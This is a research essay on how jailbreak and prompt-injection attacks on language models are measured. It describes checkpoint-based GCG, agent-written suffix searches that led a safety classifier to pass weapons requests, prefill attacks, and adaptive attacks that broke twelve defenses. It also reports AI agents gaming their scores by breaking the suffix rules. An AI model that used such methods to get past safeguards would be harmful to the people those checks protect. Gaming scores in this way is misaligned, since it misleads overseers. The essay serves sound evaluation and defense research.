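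Real attackers don't have a developer's checkpoints. This matters a great deal if the developer claims that attackers are unlikely to find a suffix that makes the finished model obey the injected instruction. It is irrelevant if the developer claims that no such suffix exists, because the suffix found with the checkpoints works on the finished model, and anyone could put it in a document.

Yang and colleagues answer this second claim with two experiments. In one, they replaced the checkpoints with blends of the undefended and defended weights,

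θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ(undefended) + λ · θ(defended),

where λ rises from 0 to 1. An attacker can compute these blends for any open model whose original and defended weights are both public. With 51 blends, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, after an average of about 1,200 steps. The 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the attack may be somewhat weaker than with real checkpoints, but it is much stronger than standard GCG.

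In the other experiment, they took a suffix from their own defended model and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model that Meta had released separately. They needed no access to that model's weights to find the suffix, which succeeded 64% of the time. Suffixes transferred only between closely related models, and those from the Mistral and Qwen models never succeeded on Meta's. Other researchers have since broken these defenses without using checkpoints.

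### Search algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini*, the 2026 study in which AI agents wrote new search algorithms, also compared searches on models that people use for safety. The agents started with code for 33 published attacks and their results. They wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, looked at the result and tried again.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe under a given policy. Chatbot operators can use it to block harmful requests before they reach the chatbot. Each attack added 30 tokens to a harmful request so that the classifier would skip its reasoning and label the request safe. *Claudini* reports results on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents hadn't seen. The best published attack succeeded on 19 of them. In two independent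 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote algorithms that succeeded on 30 and 32, using the same amount of computation per attack.

A tester using the best published attack would have failed on 21 requests, at least 13 of which had a working suffix. The attack succeeded on 19 others, so its detection power on the full set of requests was at most 19/32, or 0.59.

The gain was smaller against Meta-SecAlign-70B. The best new algorithm broke all 50 prompts and the best tuned older attack missed nine, so the older attack's detection power was exactly 0.82. A tester who gave each prompt even odds of being safe would have raised that probability to 85% after the older attack failed, although all nine prompts it missed could be broken.

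Equal computation here means equal computation per attack, excluding the computation used to develop the algorithm. The comparison with tuned older attacks is still fair in this respect, because the researchers also used a lot of computation to tune those. The agents also relied heavily on earlier work. With the full library of attacks, Claude's lowest loss in development on random target tokens was 0.12, while a run that began with only GCG and internet access got no lower than 2.12. Published papers already contained much of what was needed for a stronger search, but nobody had combined it.

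The random-target task shows most clearly what the older attacks missed, because a prompt can solve it by asking the model to repeat the ten target tokens. The table shows average losses on new targets. The middle column gives the best older attack's loss on each model, with or without tuning, and the last column gives the losses of the same agent-written algorithm on all five models.

| Model | Standard GCG | Best older attack on that model | Agent-written algorithm |
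|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

At a loss of 3.05, the model gives the ten target tokens a combined probability of about 5% at most. So on Llama-2-7B, even the best of the older attacks usually stopped far from a solution. The agent-written algorithm did worse than standard GCG on that model, although it was far ahead on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A search that does better on average can still do worse on the model a tester cares about.

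GPT-5.5, another of the agents, found the easy solution within eight attempts. The prompt was longer than the target, so the search could start with the target tokens already in the prompt. This lowered the loss on new targets to 0.04 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers accepted the shortcut as valid but excluded it from their main comparison because they wanted better search algorithms. On prompt injection, the version that used it did worse than the tuned older attacks. Yang and colleagues had similarly gained nothing from starting GCG with the target word repeated.

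The shortcut is still a useful warning about failed searches, because the older attacks all missed a solution that anyone who understood the task could have written down. Similarly, a person who understands how a model responds to language may quickly find a jailbreak that a token search would take a very long time to reach.

The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving their algorithms. After about 95 versions on the safeguard model, Claude began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, trying many random seeds, and starting each run from the best suffix of the last one. These tricks greatly lowered the loss on the request it was training on, but they didn't help when the researchers scored the final algorithms on requests the agent had never seen.

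### Token attacks and the five checks

PGD is a reference attack because it passes five checks on many image classifiers. Token attacks fail most of these checks, and some of their passes are misleading.

Cardoso and colleagues found large gaps between repeated GCG runs, even from the same starting prompt, whereas a reliable search should give nearly the same result even from different starting points. In the checkpoint study, the same algorithm succeeded 6%, 16% or 88% of the time against the same model, depending on where it started. The study's test of random restarts is weak evidence, because the search restarted only after 250 steps without progress and had a total budget of 500 steps, so each prompt got at most two starts.

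One check on a search is that running it for longer should change the result little. GCG seems to pass this check on Qwen2-1.5B with SecAlign, where its success rate stayed at 32% when it ran for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG. But Checkpoint-GCG reached 84% on the same prompts. GCG had stopped improving because it was stuck, much as PGD can loop through the same few images. On Llama-3-8B with StruQ, extra steps nearly doubled GCG's success rate, so the check would have given a tester who stopped at 500 steps a reason to continue.

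An attack on an image model should always succeed once testers lift the limit on changes, because it can then replace the whole picture. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that prompts offer no such test. Breaking some models took considerable manual effort even without constraints, so an attack that fails without constraints isn't necessarily faulty.

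Testers can instead run the attack on an undefended model. Schwinn and colleagues note that image attacks could generally break undefended classifiers of any size completely, while automated attacks on undefended language models typically succeed well under 100% of the time. GPT-2 had no safety training, but the GBDA attack made it produce a toxic phrase only 16% of the time when the attack controlled 30 tokens after the question.

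An attack's success on an undefended model also doesn't show that it can find the jailbreaks that remain in a defended one. In the checkpoint study, standard GCG succeeded on 98% to 100% of prompts when the models had no defense, and its success rate against SecAlign was 6%. SecAlign had mostly made working suffixes harder for GCG to find, so the 6% rate didn't show how well the defense worked. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid relying on an undefended model by building their test out of the defended network. A comparable test for a language model would plant a solution in the defended model, and the solution would have to be about as hard to find as a natural jailbreak.

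Exact methods or unrelated attacks should also fail before anyone treats a failed search as strong evidence of robustness. Brute force solved all of the GPT-2 problems, while ARCA solved only about one in nine. Schwinn and colleagues add that in early 2025, human jailbreakers still did better than automated attacks. Two different token attacks can also both fail on a model that isn't robust. GCG, which uses gradients, and BEAST, which doesn't, both almost always failed on Llama-3-8B with SecAlign. Someone who treated these failures as independent would have become more confident in the defense, but both attacks succeeded on most prompts once they started from the checkpoints.

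The last check is whether the same settings work across many models. AutoAttack used one set of settings on 49 image classifiers and lowered the reported accuracy of all but one. No token attack in the *Claudini* comparison was so consistent. ADC, a published attack that searches over mixtures of tokens, had the lowest loss of any method on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27, but its loss was 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B, where standard GCG did better. After 100 tuning trials on Qwen-2.5-7B, ADC's loss there fell to 5.24, but the same settings raised its loss on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89.

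## What attack success rates can and cannot compare

Researchers usually compare models, defenses and attacks by attack success rate (ASR). If the judge, the person or program that decides whether each answer is harmful, makes no mistakes, this rate is the product of two unknown numbers:

ASR = V × D.

The test measures only the product of V, the share of goals for which a successful input exists, and D, the attack's detection power on those goals.

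Suppose that models A and B each have a jailbreak for all 100 harmful requests in a test, so V is 1 for both. A search that suits A better finds 60 of A's jailbreaks but only 10 of B's. The published rates are 60% and 10%, so B looks far more robust, although a search with perfect power would break both models on every request. That perfect search would also produce rates of 60% and 10% if A were vulnerable on only 60 requests and B on only 10.

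D can't exceed 1, so V is at least as high as the ASR. Schwinn and colleagues note more generally that attacks give an upper bound on robustness and certificates give a lower bound. A is vulnerable on 60 to 100 requests and B on 10 to 100. These ranges overlap, so the rates alone don't show which model is more vulnerable. If the tester knew that the search's power on B was above 1/6, B would have fewer than 60 vulnerable requests, and A would be more vulnerable. In general, the model with the higher rate is more vulnerable unless the search's power is also higher on that model, by at least the same factor as the rate.

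A search's power to find successful attacks can differ greatly between models. In the checkpoint study, standard GCG's success rates against Mistral-7B with StruQ and Llama-3-8B with SecAlign differed by 82 percentage points. When the search started from checkpoints, the gap was 12 points.

### When a shared attack ranks models correctly

Success rates from the same attack can rank models by robustness if the attack has similar power on all of them, or if the rates differ by more than differences in power could explain. Testers rarely know an attack's power, but they can check whether a different kind of search produces the same ranking.

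In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe such a check on FAR.AI's ranking. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them public, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the experts found 385 and 231. But both methods revealed largely the same weaknesses. Across the ten pairs of model and area, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93.

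Both methods used the same 67 techniques, so they would miss the same weaknesses. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, including GCG. The counts also can't rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because both counts were zero.

In other tests, the ranking depends on the attack. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models' robustness out of 100. Under PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers, Claude-3.5 scored 41 and Grok 4 scored 23. Under Cipher, which disguises the request in code, Claude-3.5 scored 72 and Grok 4 scored almost 100. Grok 4 is slightly ahead on the average of three attacks, but without Cipher it would be about ten points behind.

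An average over many attacks can also hide a serious weakness. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same software and judge. GPT-OSS-120B had an average ASR of 9%. Half of the attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded on 82% of goals. If the judge was right, the average power of the 30 attacks on this model was at most 0.11.

Training a model against one attack can protect it from that attack more than from others. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) gives the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. R2D2 also holds up relatively well against other attacks that aim for the same target phrases, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR. Ranking it against other models by their GCG results would therefore be misleading.

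### Comparing like with like

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities behind the rates be meaningful to compare, and measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure its quantity. In the paper's medical analogy, if more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, however large the trial.

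One published comparison made a similar mistake. It reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, and 0.31 for GCG, both on Llama 2 13B Chat. For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. GCG ran for 500 steps, and the researchers then drew a single answer. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among 392 would be

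1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest instead testing 392 of the suffixes that GCG produces during its search. This could change the result considerably, since Liao and Sun found far more jailbreaks by testing every candidate than by testing only the one with the lowest loss.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 49 answers per request under each setting. The average chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, lowered the chance for many requests but raised it slightly for others where it had been almost zero. With 49 tries, even a small chance often produces a success, so the share of requests with at least one success rose.

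One experiment tested the effect of repetition alone. Each of 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods was sent to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In the original comparison, plain requests with one answer each scored 31%, the best jailbreak scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. But a new attack that gets 50 tries should clearly beat 50 plain requests.

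Some of the 83% may not be real jailbreaks. Many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found, for example, that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high temperature can also produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for compliance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at a more typical temperature of 0.8 in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times. The success rate was 100% when they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase, and 50% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Plain repetition seems to work, but much less often than the most lenient count suggests.

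The term "attack success rate" can also refer to different calculations. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 and the attacker makes five independent attempts per goal. Then 50% of attempts succeed, 97% of goals have at least one success, and 3% of goals succeed on all five attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts successful attempts, most studies count goals with at least one success, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts only goals on which every attempt succeeds. Making more attempts per goal raises the rate if one success is enough and lowers it if every attempt must succeed.

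Even a comparison that meets both conditions may not rank models by worst-case robustness, because the quantity that Chouldechova and colleagues define depends on the attack as well as the model. A tester can measure exactly how often a weak attack succeeds on two models and still not know which model can be jailbroken on more requests.

### One output or fifty

Many attacks search for a prompt and then test it on a single output, usually the one the model produces by always choosing the most likely token. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for 250 steps on each of 100 harmful requests and compared the success rate with one sampled output to the rate with 50. The last column of the table gives the highest detection power a single output could have had, if the judge was right.

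| Model | 1 output | 50 outputs | Highest possible power of 1 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to refuse even after starting to comply | 4% | 52% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% | 0.18 |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 when judged on one output, but less robust when judged on 50. Beyer and colleagues attribute this reversal to Gemma's rare but severely harmful answers.

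Which of two models is riskier can depend on how many times an attacker can try each request. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time on every request, while another always gives one on 30% of requests and never on the rest. With one output per request, the attack success rate is 5% for the first model and 30% for the second. With 50 independent outputs per request, counting any harmful output as a success, the rate rises to 92% for the first model and stays at 30% for the second.

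A single output is also an unreliable way to judge an individual prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports sampling ten answers to each prompt and scoring them for harm. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included both the lowest and the highest possible score.

### When the judge is wrong

People can't read every answer in a large test, so researchers usually leave the judging to a program, often another language model. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. For tests with one output per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

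expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

They apply it to two equally vulnerable systems, with α = 0.5, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The judge can still make different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. If it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one system, the expected ASR is 0.60. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the other, the expected ASR is 0.46, and the whole 14-point difference comes from the judge.

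Changing the judge has reversed published rankings. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, respectively.

Rankings of attacks can change just as much with the scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when they counted answers without refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model scored the answers. When they read the answers selected for Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, so these answers contained no refusal but were no use to an attacker.

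The stricter judge may be wrong in other cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most clear refusals, so the result doesn't mean that the judges are wrong about half of all answers. But the flagged answers are the ones that a published ASR counts as successes.

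The same study corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N jailbreaking had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% and independent errors would wrongly report a success on

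1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

of goals if the attack made 50 attempts on each and none succeeded.

Lenient judges therefore inflate the ASR, especially when there are many tries, while weak searches and single outputs deflate it. These errors don't reliably cancel, because they affect different goals. Suppose one model has no jailbreaks at all, but 50 tries and a 1% FPR give it an ASR of about 40%. Another model has a jailbreak for every goal, but a search with a power of 0.4 and no judging errors also gives it an ASR of 40%. A better judge would lower the first model's ASR toward zero, and a better search would raise the second's toward 100%. False positives also mean that the ASR is no longer a lower limit on the share of vulnerable goals.

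### Comparing attacks on the same model

If two attacks target the same model and the same goals under one threat model, V is the same for both. With an accurate judge, the ratio of their success rates then equals the ratio of their detection powers. The ASR is therefore better for comparing attacks than for comparing models, provided the attacks get equal resources.

Nguyen and colleagues show how unequal resources can decide which attack has the higher success rate. They compared two attacks on Vicuna: DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, and rewriting, which has the model rephrase the request. DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. Rewriting got five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When they gave DeepInception five answers and rewriting a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's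 rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. The change also left rewriting with fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can depend on the number of attempts, even when both get the same number. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, with random changes to a request's letters and capitalization. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per request, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. Readers would need a curve of success rate against attempts, rather than a single rate for each attack, to see this reversal.

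Attempts also differ in how much computation they take. One GCG step takes about as much as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens, according to the sampling study by Beyer and colleagues. Shifting computation from search to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points without increasing the total. Of the five attacks they studied, only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts as the search went on. The other attacks may therefore succeed partly through repeated attempts rather than better prompts.

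The number of outputs sampled per request also affects which loss looks best. Beyer and colleagues replaced GCG's target phrase with a loss that makes the model's first word as unpredictable as possible. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new loss had a lower attack success rate than the original with one output per request (29% versus 37%) but a higher rate with 50 (84% versus 79%). A researcher who sampled only one output per request would probably have discarded the new loss.

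Suffix length and tuning can also bias a comparison. The suffix length that works best for one attack may make another less effective, and if a new attack is tuned on the target model, the baselines should be too.

Small differences in attack success rates may come from software settings or chance. In their position paper, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with a system prompt, using several reasonable software settings, and got success rates from 71% to 85%. They also calculate that 75 successes on 150 goals give a 95% interval from 42% to 58%. A new attack that beats GCG by ten percentage points on 150 goals may therefore not be better.

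### What a report should state

Drawing on the recommendations of Nguyen, Chouldechova, Beyer and their colleagues, a report of an ASR should state:

- **Goals and access:** which requests the researchers used, how they chose them, and what the attacker could see and change.
- **Success:** what counts as a harmful answer, and whether the rate counts attempts, goals with at least one success, or goals on which every attempt succeeded.
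- **Outputs:** how many answers the researchers sampled per goal, at what temperature and with what system prompt.
- **Effort:** each attack's computation, suffix length, restarts, stopping rule and tuning.
- **Baseline:** how often plain requests succeed with the same number of outputs.
- **Judge:** its error rates against human labels for each model and attack, and whether it also guided the search. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense.
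- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval, and how much the rate varies between complete runs.

A claim about the model's robustness also needs an estimate of how often the attack finds a jailbreak on that model when one exists. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 goals, and the researchers confirm all 30 by hand. In a known-answer test built from the same model, the attack finds 40% of the planted solutions. If the planted solutions are about as hard to find as natural jailbreaks, the model is vulnerable on roughly 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% of goals. If the attack had found 90% of the planted solutions, the estimate would be 33%.

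## Testing a defense when no attack is known to be near-optimal

Researchers who propose a defense usually report that it lowers attack success rates. But a defense can lower them by removing inputs that jailbreak the model, or just by making those inputs harder for a particular search to find.

Suppose 90 of 100 harmful requests have a working suffix, and a search finds one for 81 of those 90, giving an attack success rate (ASR) of 81%. One defense removes every working suffix for 80 of the 90 requests, and the search succeeds on 9 of the remaining 10. Another defense leaves working suffixes for all 90, but the search now finds one for only 9 of them. The measured ASR is 9% for both defenses, but a perfect search would succeed on 10 requests against the first and 90 against the second. In the checkpoint study, SecAlign on Llama-3-8B resembled the second defense: standard GCG almost always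 failed, although most prompts still had a working suffix.

### How training against GCG can hide jailbreaks

*HarmBench* (2024) describes how developers trained R2D2, the model meant to resist GCG, by running GCG against it during training. The developers kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and, at each of 500 training steps, ran five GCG steps on each of eight prompts from the pool. This came to 20,000 GCG steps, the same number as in 40 standard attacks. After training, GCG succeeded on only 5.9% of goals against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

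All GCG prompts have the same structure, a harmful request followed by a suffix. A model trained to refuse them can do well by learning to refuse prompts with that structure, without becoming more likely to refuse the same request in another form. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* took advantage of this when attacking R2D2. A handwritten template with an optimized suffix succeeded on only 12% of 50 harmful requests. A prompt containing an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate then succeeded on 90% without any search, and on all of them after random search added a suffix.

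Training could also make the loss that GCG minimizes a poor guide to whether a suffix works. Suppose that, given some suffix, a model begins a harmful answer with the target phrase with probability 0.5 and with other words with probability 0.1. Training then cuts the first probability to 0.001 but raises the second to 0.4. GCG's loss rises from 0.7 to 6.9, so the suffix looks useless, even though the chance of a harmful answer has only fallen from 0.6 to 0.4.

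*HarmBench* found that R2D2's training improved robustness against every attack tested, not just GCG, though less against some than others. But no one could have predicted from GCG's 5.9% success rate that a different prompt would succeed 90% of the time.

### Early adaptive attacks on chatbots

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the defense being tested. Athalye and colleagues had used such attacks to break image defenses that obfuscated their gradients. The 2024 study that broke R2D2 applied the same principle to chatbots, using one attack per model rather than one per request.

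On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the study's standard template never worked. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. The template also never worked on GPT-4o, but a version rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests, and adding random search raised this to 100%. Suffixes found on GPT-4 never worked on Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of the model's answer, and attacks that did so always succeeded.

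On each of these three models, one attack failed on every request and another succeeded on every request, so a tester's result depended on how well the attack suited the model. No single attack worked well on all three. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers found many false positives on Claude 2.1. The models are now old.

### Twelve defenses, each with its own attack

In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2026, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each of the 12 defenses they tested. The near-zero attack success rates first reported for most of these defenses had typically come from fixed lists of old prompts or general-purpose searches that used little computation.

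The researchers used four families of attack. The gradient attack was GCG, which they used on only one defense. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes a prompt, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. It runs 32 separate sessions per goal, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds of prompt that scored well.

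The search attack keeps a pool of promising prompts and has a language model rewrite them, using up to 800 queries to the defended system. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass/fail score wouldn't show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. For the fourth family, human testing, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the best automated attack result for each defense. Seven of the defenses protect a separate model, and their rates are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

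| Kind | Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks or transforms untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
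| Training | Circuit breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful output | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers to the user's request | Search | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Detects suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 94% |
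| Filtering | PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Detects suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but showed nothing about the defense.

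The attack on Data Sentinel shows that an adaptive attack can look like a failure before it succeeds, so a tester who stops early may wrongly report that the defense held. At first the defense blocked nearly everything. Midway through training, the attacking model found a few prompts that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into one that got past the defense.

The search also succeeded more often when it used details of how the defense works. MELON runs the model a second time, asking it to summarize the material it has read, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions as in the first run. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without these details. With full details, it found injections that took effect only when the model was not summarizing, and succeeded 95% of the time.

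These attacks needed few attempts. The median successful search against Spotlighting took 14 queries, while a standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidates. The number of candidates tested in a failed search is therefore a poor measure of the search's strength.

### Results that were less complete

PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it also interfered with legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an assistant handles email, travel bookings and similar jobs. The attack results come from 80 scenarios, so the 95% interval around PIGuard's 71% is about 60% to 80%.

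GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack. The search succeeded on 75% of scenarios when the model had no added defense and on 47% with Spotlighting. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so it could not have shown whether any of the defenses helped. Nasr and colleagues expect more runs per scenario would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they suspect parallel runs would help more than longer ones.

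The comparison with human testers covered 29 scenarios, each combining a task with a model and, in most cases, a defense. The human testers collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. Since all 29 were breakable, the search's detection power on them was 0.69. If a tester initially puts the chance that a scenario is safe at 10%, a failed search with that power would raise it only to 26%.

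The comparison was uneven because the search had one run per scenario, while up to several hundred people could try each scenario independently. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. So the human advantage came partly from the number of people, and running the search several times would probably have narrowed the gap.

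Most individual human attempts also failed. On GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, at most 0.3% of submissions worked. Participants' success rate per submission was sometimes higher with a defense than without it, probably due more to who was trying and what they had already learned than to the defense.

The attack success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense and the benchmarks differ. For example, the 100% for circuit breakers comes from harmful requests typed by the user, while the 71% for PIGuard comes from instructions hidden in an assistant's data. The search also used the filters' confidence scores, which an ordinary attacker may not have. The study left out defenses that plan an assistant's actions before it reads untrusted material, because the attacks would have been certain to fail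 in most scenarios.

The 12 defenses weren't a random sample either. If they had been, breaking all 12 would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 22% of such defenses are robust. This is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that a tester should start out doubting any new defense of these kinds.

### How defense developers have responded

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) cites the search attack and states that its model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". In the paper's own tests on one benchmark, fixed injections succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter model 0.5% of the time, while GCG, an adaptive attack, succeeded 47.1% of the time. GCG succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended model, so the defense did make the attack harder.

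GCG succeeded on only 20.7% of prompts against the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version, mostly because its search was weak. An algorithm written by an AI agent in the *Claudini* study reached 92% on the same model. Judged by GCG alone, the smaller model would look much more robust than the larger one.

*SecPO* (2026) describes a newer defense that trains a model against attacks that adapt during training. At each attack step, one language model proposes several wordings of an injection, another judges which worked best, and the defended model trains on that one. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimized during training, and only to the kinds of attack used. R2D2 was trained this way against GCG, and a different kind of prompt broke it. A convincing test of such a defense therefore needs attacks unlike the ones in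 its training.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) first retested seven older defenses. They compared the most successful fixed attack on each defense with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. They explain that these defenses react to how an injection looks or behaves, so an attacker can keep the instruction and change whatever the defense checks. For instance, a filter trained on commands may pass the same instruction when it is worded as a remark.

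The paper's own defense, RETA, trains the model to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. None of the six adaptive attacks reached a 10% success rate against it, and the average was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. This is better evidence of robustness than a low rate on a fixed benchmark, because the same attacks had often succeeded against older defenses.

But the evaluation used only 40 test cases per model. Six attacks on each case make 240 runs per model, so the averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes. If each success was on a different case, the attacks together broke 18% of cases on one model and 23% on the other. An attacker can try all six, so this combined rate matters more than the average. The threat model also excluded gradient-based attacks, and no outside team took part in this evaluation.

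### How adaptive tests can still fail

Many other studies from 2026 use adaptive attacks, some with far more effort than others. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker full knowledge of each defense's rules and prompts but no access to weights, and allows up to ten rounds of refinement. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) goes further by training a separate attacking model against each defended model. *PISmith* (2026) also trains an attacking model, and tests eight defenses across 13 datasets. None of the leading defenses both resisted its attacks and stayed useful for ordinary tasks.

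An attacking model can fail because its training never gets started. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) calls this a cold-start problem, because if every attempt against a strong model fails, the attacker gets no signal about what to change. For example, an untrained attacker that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success in its first 1,000, and if failures all score the same, it learns nothing from them. The study solves this by training the attacker on a series of increasingly robust models, much as Checkpoint-GCG moves through a series of checkpoints. The resulting attacker showed that leading models and current defenses were still vulnerable.

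Some apparent gains from adaptation may come from repetition. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack assistants in 21 scenarios. The first attempt succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, and the rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds and could see earlier responses. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 14% of the time. It's hard to say how much adapting helped without also testing an attacker that makes 15 attempts without seeing the responses.

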